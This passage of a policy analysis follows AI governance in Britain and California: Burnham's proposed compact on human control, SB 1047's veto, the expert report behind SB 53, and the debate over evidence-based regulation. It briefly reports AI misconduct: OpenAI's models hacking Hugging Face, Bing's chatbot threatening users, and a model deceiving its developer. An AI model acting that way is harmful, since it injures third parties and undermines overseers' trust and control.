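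### Burnham's call for human control

On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it. Companies already use AI to build their next models, and the directors could not say whether AI might eventually do this without any human involvement. The next day Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that nations must agree that humans will always keep control of AI.

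Burnham handled the advice well. He read out the directors' statement that they "remain highly uncertain", whereas British officials had left out the pathogen committee's doubts in 2013. He also published the letter the same afternoon, so anyone could compare it with what he had said.

The letter cites Anthropic's estimate that AI led 26% of the company's research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, to illustrate how quickly AI is taking over research. Only Anthropic could supply that figure, so Burnham was trusting the institute, which was in turn trusting the company.

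Burnham wants the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" when Britain hosts its summit in November 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
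- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The institute is to publish proposed standards before a G20 meeting in Miami in December. Burnham will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, and the Budget provided £500 million for testing advanced AI, defending against cyberattacks and protecting public services.

The letter cannot have started all this, because it arrived only the day before. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), a transcript published by the committee member who questioned the prime minister, shows Burnham crediting conversations with the institute, AI companies and other leaders. He also thanked Sunak for creating the institute. But the committee that Byrne chairs had proposed similar principles two weeks earlier, and Burnham had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20's agenda. Some people in the companies were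 also asking governments to intervene, and an apparently AI-assisted cyberattack had just disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions. The institute probably influenced what Burnham said and made it more believable, but he had several other reasons to speak.

The money and the Cabinet committee are real changes, though neither limits what a company may build. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help, but his announcement included no legal right to examine their models. The compact would have little effect without the United States, where most of the leading companies are based. In September Trump had written that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

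## California's expert group and its frontier AI law

California passed a law about catastrophic risks from AI while Britain was still relying on voluntary testing. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* calls it the first state law aimed specifically at the safety of frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed State Senator Scott Wiener's first bill on the subject, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, exactly a year later. In between, a group of academics that Newsom had chosen published its advice on frontier AI.

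### The bill that Newsom vetoed

SB 1047 covered models that cost at least $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to allow outside safety audits and be able to shut a model down in an emergency. The bill would also have clarified when they were liable for harm, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). A new state Board of Frontier Models would have overseen them. Wiener softened the bill in August 2024 on the industry's advice, for example by dropping a penalty for perjury, according to a legal summary by Bustamante. It then passed the Assembly 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9.

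Prominent AI researchers disagreed about SB 1047. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed the bill, as Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reported. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist often called the "godmother of AI", was a well-known opponent. A governor unable to judge the science therefore couldn't decide by relying on the researchers' reputations. Several of the largest AI developers opposed the bill, and the state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber (2024), thanked Newsom for the veto.

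In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he thought the bill could give the public a "false sense of security", because it selected models by their cost and the computing power used to train them, and smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether anyone was using a model for something risky. He wrote that a California-only approach might be justified, but that it "must be based on empirical evidence and science".

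### An expert group with a sceptic among its leaders

Newsom announced the same day that a group of experts would help the state. Li led the group with Jennifer Chayes, dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. According to the governor's press release, *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws*, Newsom wanted "workable guardrails" based on a scientific analysis of what frontier models could do and where they were heading. The group could not write law, and in its report it took no side on any bill.

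The group published a draft in March 2025 and received more than 60 responses. Academics, businesses and civil society groups each sent at least a quarter of them. Some respondents objected to the draft's comparisons with tobacco and oil companies, because AI companies already publish safety reports voluntarily. Others wanted precise definitions instead of broad guidance. The outside reviewers included Bengio and Arvind Narayanan, who disagree about how seriously to take the worst dangers.

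The group kept the comparisons and added newer evidence of risk. One item was that OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test. It also strengthened its warning against relying on computing power to decide which models to regulate. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published the final version that June. Its eight principles are roughly these:

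1. Use targeted measures that balance AI's benefits against its material risks.
2. Count modelling, experiments and historical comparisons as evidence, as well as harm that has already happened.
3. Act early, because first choices about design and rules are hard to undo.
4. Give companies reasons to be open about their safety practices.
5. Require more transparency, since the industry is secretive about important matters.
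6. Protect whistleblowers, support evaluation by third parties and share information with the public.
7. Collect reports of harmful incidents after models are in use.
8. Choose thresholds that fit the purpose of each rule, and keep them adaptable.

The group summed up its approach as "trust but verify". Companies know their models best, so officials should use that knowledge, but someone independent should check it. ExxonMobil, for example, publicly stressed the uncertainty of global warming even though its own researchers had predicted it fairly accurately. The second principle matters most for catastrophic risk. As the group pointed out, people can predict what a nuclear weapon would do without watching one explode.

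### What the law took from the report

Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, before the draft appeared. By 5 September the Assembly had added the main requirements for safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to a California Legislature analysis. The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), names the expert group and repeats several of its principles almost word for word. However, legislators removed third-party evaluation from the group's sentence listing key ways to increase transparency.

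| Subject | The group's advice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety practices | Companies should disclose risks, safeguards, security and testing | Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model |
| Outside evaluation | Essential, with legal protection for independent researchers | Large developers need only describe how far they used outside evaluators; researchers get no protection |
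| Incidents | Developers must report and users may; start with a narrow definition | Developers must report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; the public may report; the definition is narrow |
| Whistleblowers | Consider covering contractors, and dangers that break no law | Covers dangers that break no law, but only for employees who work on these risks |
| Who is covered | Do not use computing power alone; avoid general measures of company size | Models above a set amount of computing power, with heavier duties for companies whose revenue exceeds $500 million |

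The law also forbids developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. This gives officials a legal reason to put more trust in what companies tell them, though the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. That threshold is much lower than the one used in most research on the subject.

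The best evidence that legislators used the report is the law's clause on thresholds. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review every year which models and companies the law should cover. It must consider how early a developer can tell that it is covered, how simple this is to work out, and whether outsiders can check. The group had proposed almost exactly these criteria. The overlap is better evidence than praise for the report, which politicians may offer for show, because they gain little by copying technical criteria.

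Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* notes that earlier proposals included mandatory audits and a kill switch, but SB 53 has neither. The expert group had not recommended a kill switch, so only the omission of audits goes against its advice.

### Why Newsom signed the second bill

Newsom had picked the group's leaders, so he presumably trusted them. Li had opposed SB 1047, which probably made the group's support for new rules more persuasive to him and to the industry, since she was hard to dismiss as an alarmist. But no record comparable to the notes of Kissinger's telephone calls shows what Newsom thought of the advice, and several other explanations fit the facts at least as well.

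The simplest explanation for why Newsom signed SB 53 after vetoing SB 1047 is that SB 53 demanded less of developers. His main stated objection to SB 1047 applies almost equally to SB 53, which also selects models by computing power and ignores how people use them. He signed it anyway, which suggests that the lighter duties mattered more to him than the objection did.

Companies had also softened their opposition. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025 and praised the group's "trust but verify" approach, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. OpenAI still had concerns. The group may have made it easier for a company to support the bill, but the leading developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so the law placed little extra burden on them.

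The federal government had changed too. In his veto message, Newsom had pointed to guidance that the American AI Safety Institute was preparing under President Biden. By June 2025 Trump was in office and, as TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of 'Irreversible Harms'* reported, Republicans had proposed a ten-year ban on state AI rules. Newsom, a Democrat who was likely to run for president, now had a political reason to sign a frontier AI bill.

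California would probably have passed some transparency law without the group. Three advocacy organisations were sponsoring Wiener's bill, and Illinois and New York were already considering similar bills when the group finished its report. Both states have since adopted similar laws. The group seems to have shaped the details of California's law and made it easier for Newsom to sign a bill from Wiener, whose earlier bill he had vetoed the year before.

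### How much evidence is enough?

Newsom's demand for "empirical evidence and science" was part of a wider dispute. Several members of Congress from California had urged him to veto SB 1047, arguing that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties. In a 2024 essay, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Rishi Bommasani, Li and 15 others argued that governments should have strong evidence of the risks before adopting "highly committal" policies. A costly rule based on a wrong guess can do harm and be hard to reverse. They wanted research on marginal risk, meaning the danger AI adds beyond what people could already do with older tools such as search engines.

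Bommasani was also a lead writer of the 2025 California report, which develops this position. It accepts that the science of testing AI is immature, and recommends policies that generate evidence, such as incident reporting. In his later paper on the NeurIPS conference, Bommasani counts theory and simulation as rigorous evidence if the methods are sound and others can repeat them, so he does not ask governments to wait for deaths before acting.

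In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply that demanding strong evidence before regulating can prevent anyone from collecting it. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot had threatened users in 2023. Some harms are hard to measure, and a good safety record can mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded. Tobacco and oil companies used calls for more research to delay regulation for years.

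Casper and colleagues base their solution on a distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, and process rules, which govern how they go about it, for instance by making them document risks. They accept that ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because the rule will produce the missing information. They even defend thresholds based on computing power for process rules, since a mistake means only that some company does unnecessary paperwork. They list 15 process rules, and by a rough count SB 53 contains about half of them.

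They also accuse the 2024 essay of hiding conflicts of interest. Five of its 17 authors, including Li and the Stanford computer scientist Percy Liang, had ties to AI companies that it did not disclose. The essay later acknowledged that some authors had unlisted affiliations, but did not name them. The California report likewise lists Li and Liang only under Stanford. Officials needed to know about these ties to decide how far to rely on the authors, though the ties do not make either document wrong.

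The two sides disagree less about policy than they seem to. Bommasani and colleagues support disclosure and tell the same history of tobacco, and Casper and colleagues thank Bommasani for discussions. They differ mainly in emphasis, which matters because politicians can repeat a slogan without its qualifications. Newsom used the language of evidence to reject a whole bill, although the audits it required were a process rule that would have produced evidence.

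Casper and colleagues have the better argument about rules that cost companies little. Even a 2% chance of disaster could justify making a company publish its safety plan, but it would be a much weaker reason to order a profitable model shut down. Their argument is less convincing for audits than for paperwork, because serious audits are expensive and the science behind them is young.

### The law's first year

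SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. In February Wiener said it was too soon to judge the law, and predicted that audits might return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). The public still has little evidence for judging the law, because companies' incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law and the first anonymised summary is not due until January 2027.

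The first big test came in July, when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. SB 53 mostly requires reports of incidents that injure or kill people or cause a catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, but an AI can hack another company without doing any of these things. The experts had recommended starting with a narrow definition so that trivial reports would not bury serious ones. This made administrative sense, but it left the state likely to miss the kind of warning it most needed.

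On 16 November the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* gives the grounds as public nuisance and unfair competition, both much older areas of law than SB 53. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that every major AI company has faced the same problem and that it has been open about its own. Bonta's office said OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions, so the state had evidently not obtained all the information it wanted through SB 53.

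Newsom has moved closer to the bill he vetoed. In September 2026 he signed two laws that set up a system of independent auditors, as CBS News reported in *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. He also ordered officials to work on a kill switch and wider incident reporting, with advice from a second expert group. One of its four members, Gillian Hadfield, had reviewed the first group's draft, and another, Alondra Nelson, had co-written the 2024 essay on evidence. The hackings appear to have done more than the first group's advice to change Newsom's mind about audits, though the advisers had proposals ready when he wanted them.

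The resulting report came out in November. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists recommendations that would fill several gaps in SB 53:

- mandatory testing by licensed auditors
- incident reports within 48 hours
- protection for whistleblowers who are contractors or former employees
- power for the state to limit the use of AI to design AI.

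The experts also suggested that the state consider assigning auditors to companies. An employee of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had told state senators that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies.

Officials could use the proposed kill switch to halt a model immediately if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, and a court would review the order afterwards, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. None of this is binding. Legislators return on 7 December, and Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, will probably decide whether to sign any resulting bill.

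The federal government could still override the state. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that creating a task force does not cancel any state law. National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the department joined a suit by Elon Musk's xAI against a Colorado law on discrimination by AI. The department has apparently not brought a similar case against SB 53.

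Congress is a more serious threat. A draft bill from a Republican and a Democrat in the House would stop states for three years from enforcing laws aimed at the development of AI models, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. It would also make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks, so much of what the first group recommended could survive in federal law. But California would probably have to wait three years before it could use a kill switch.
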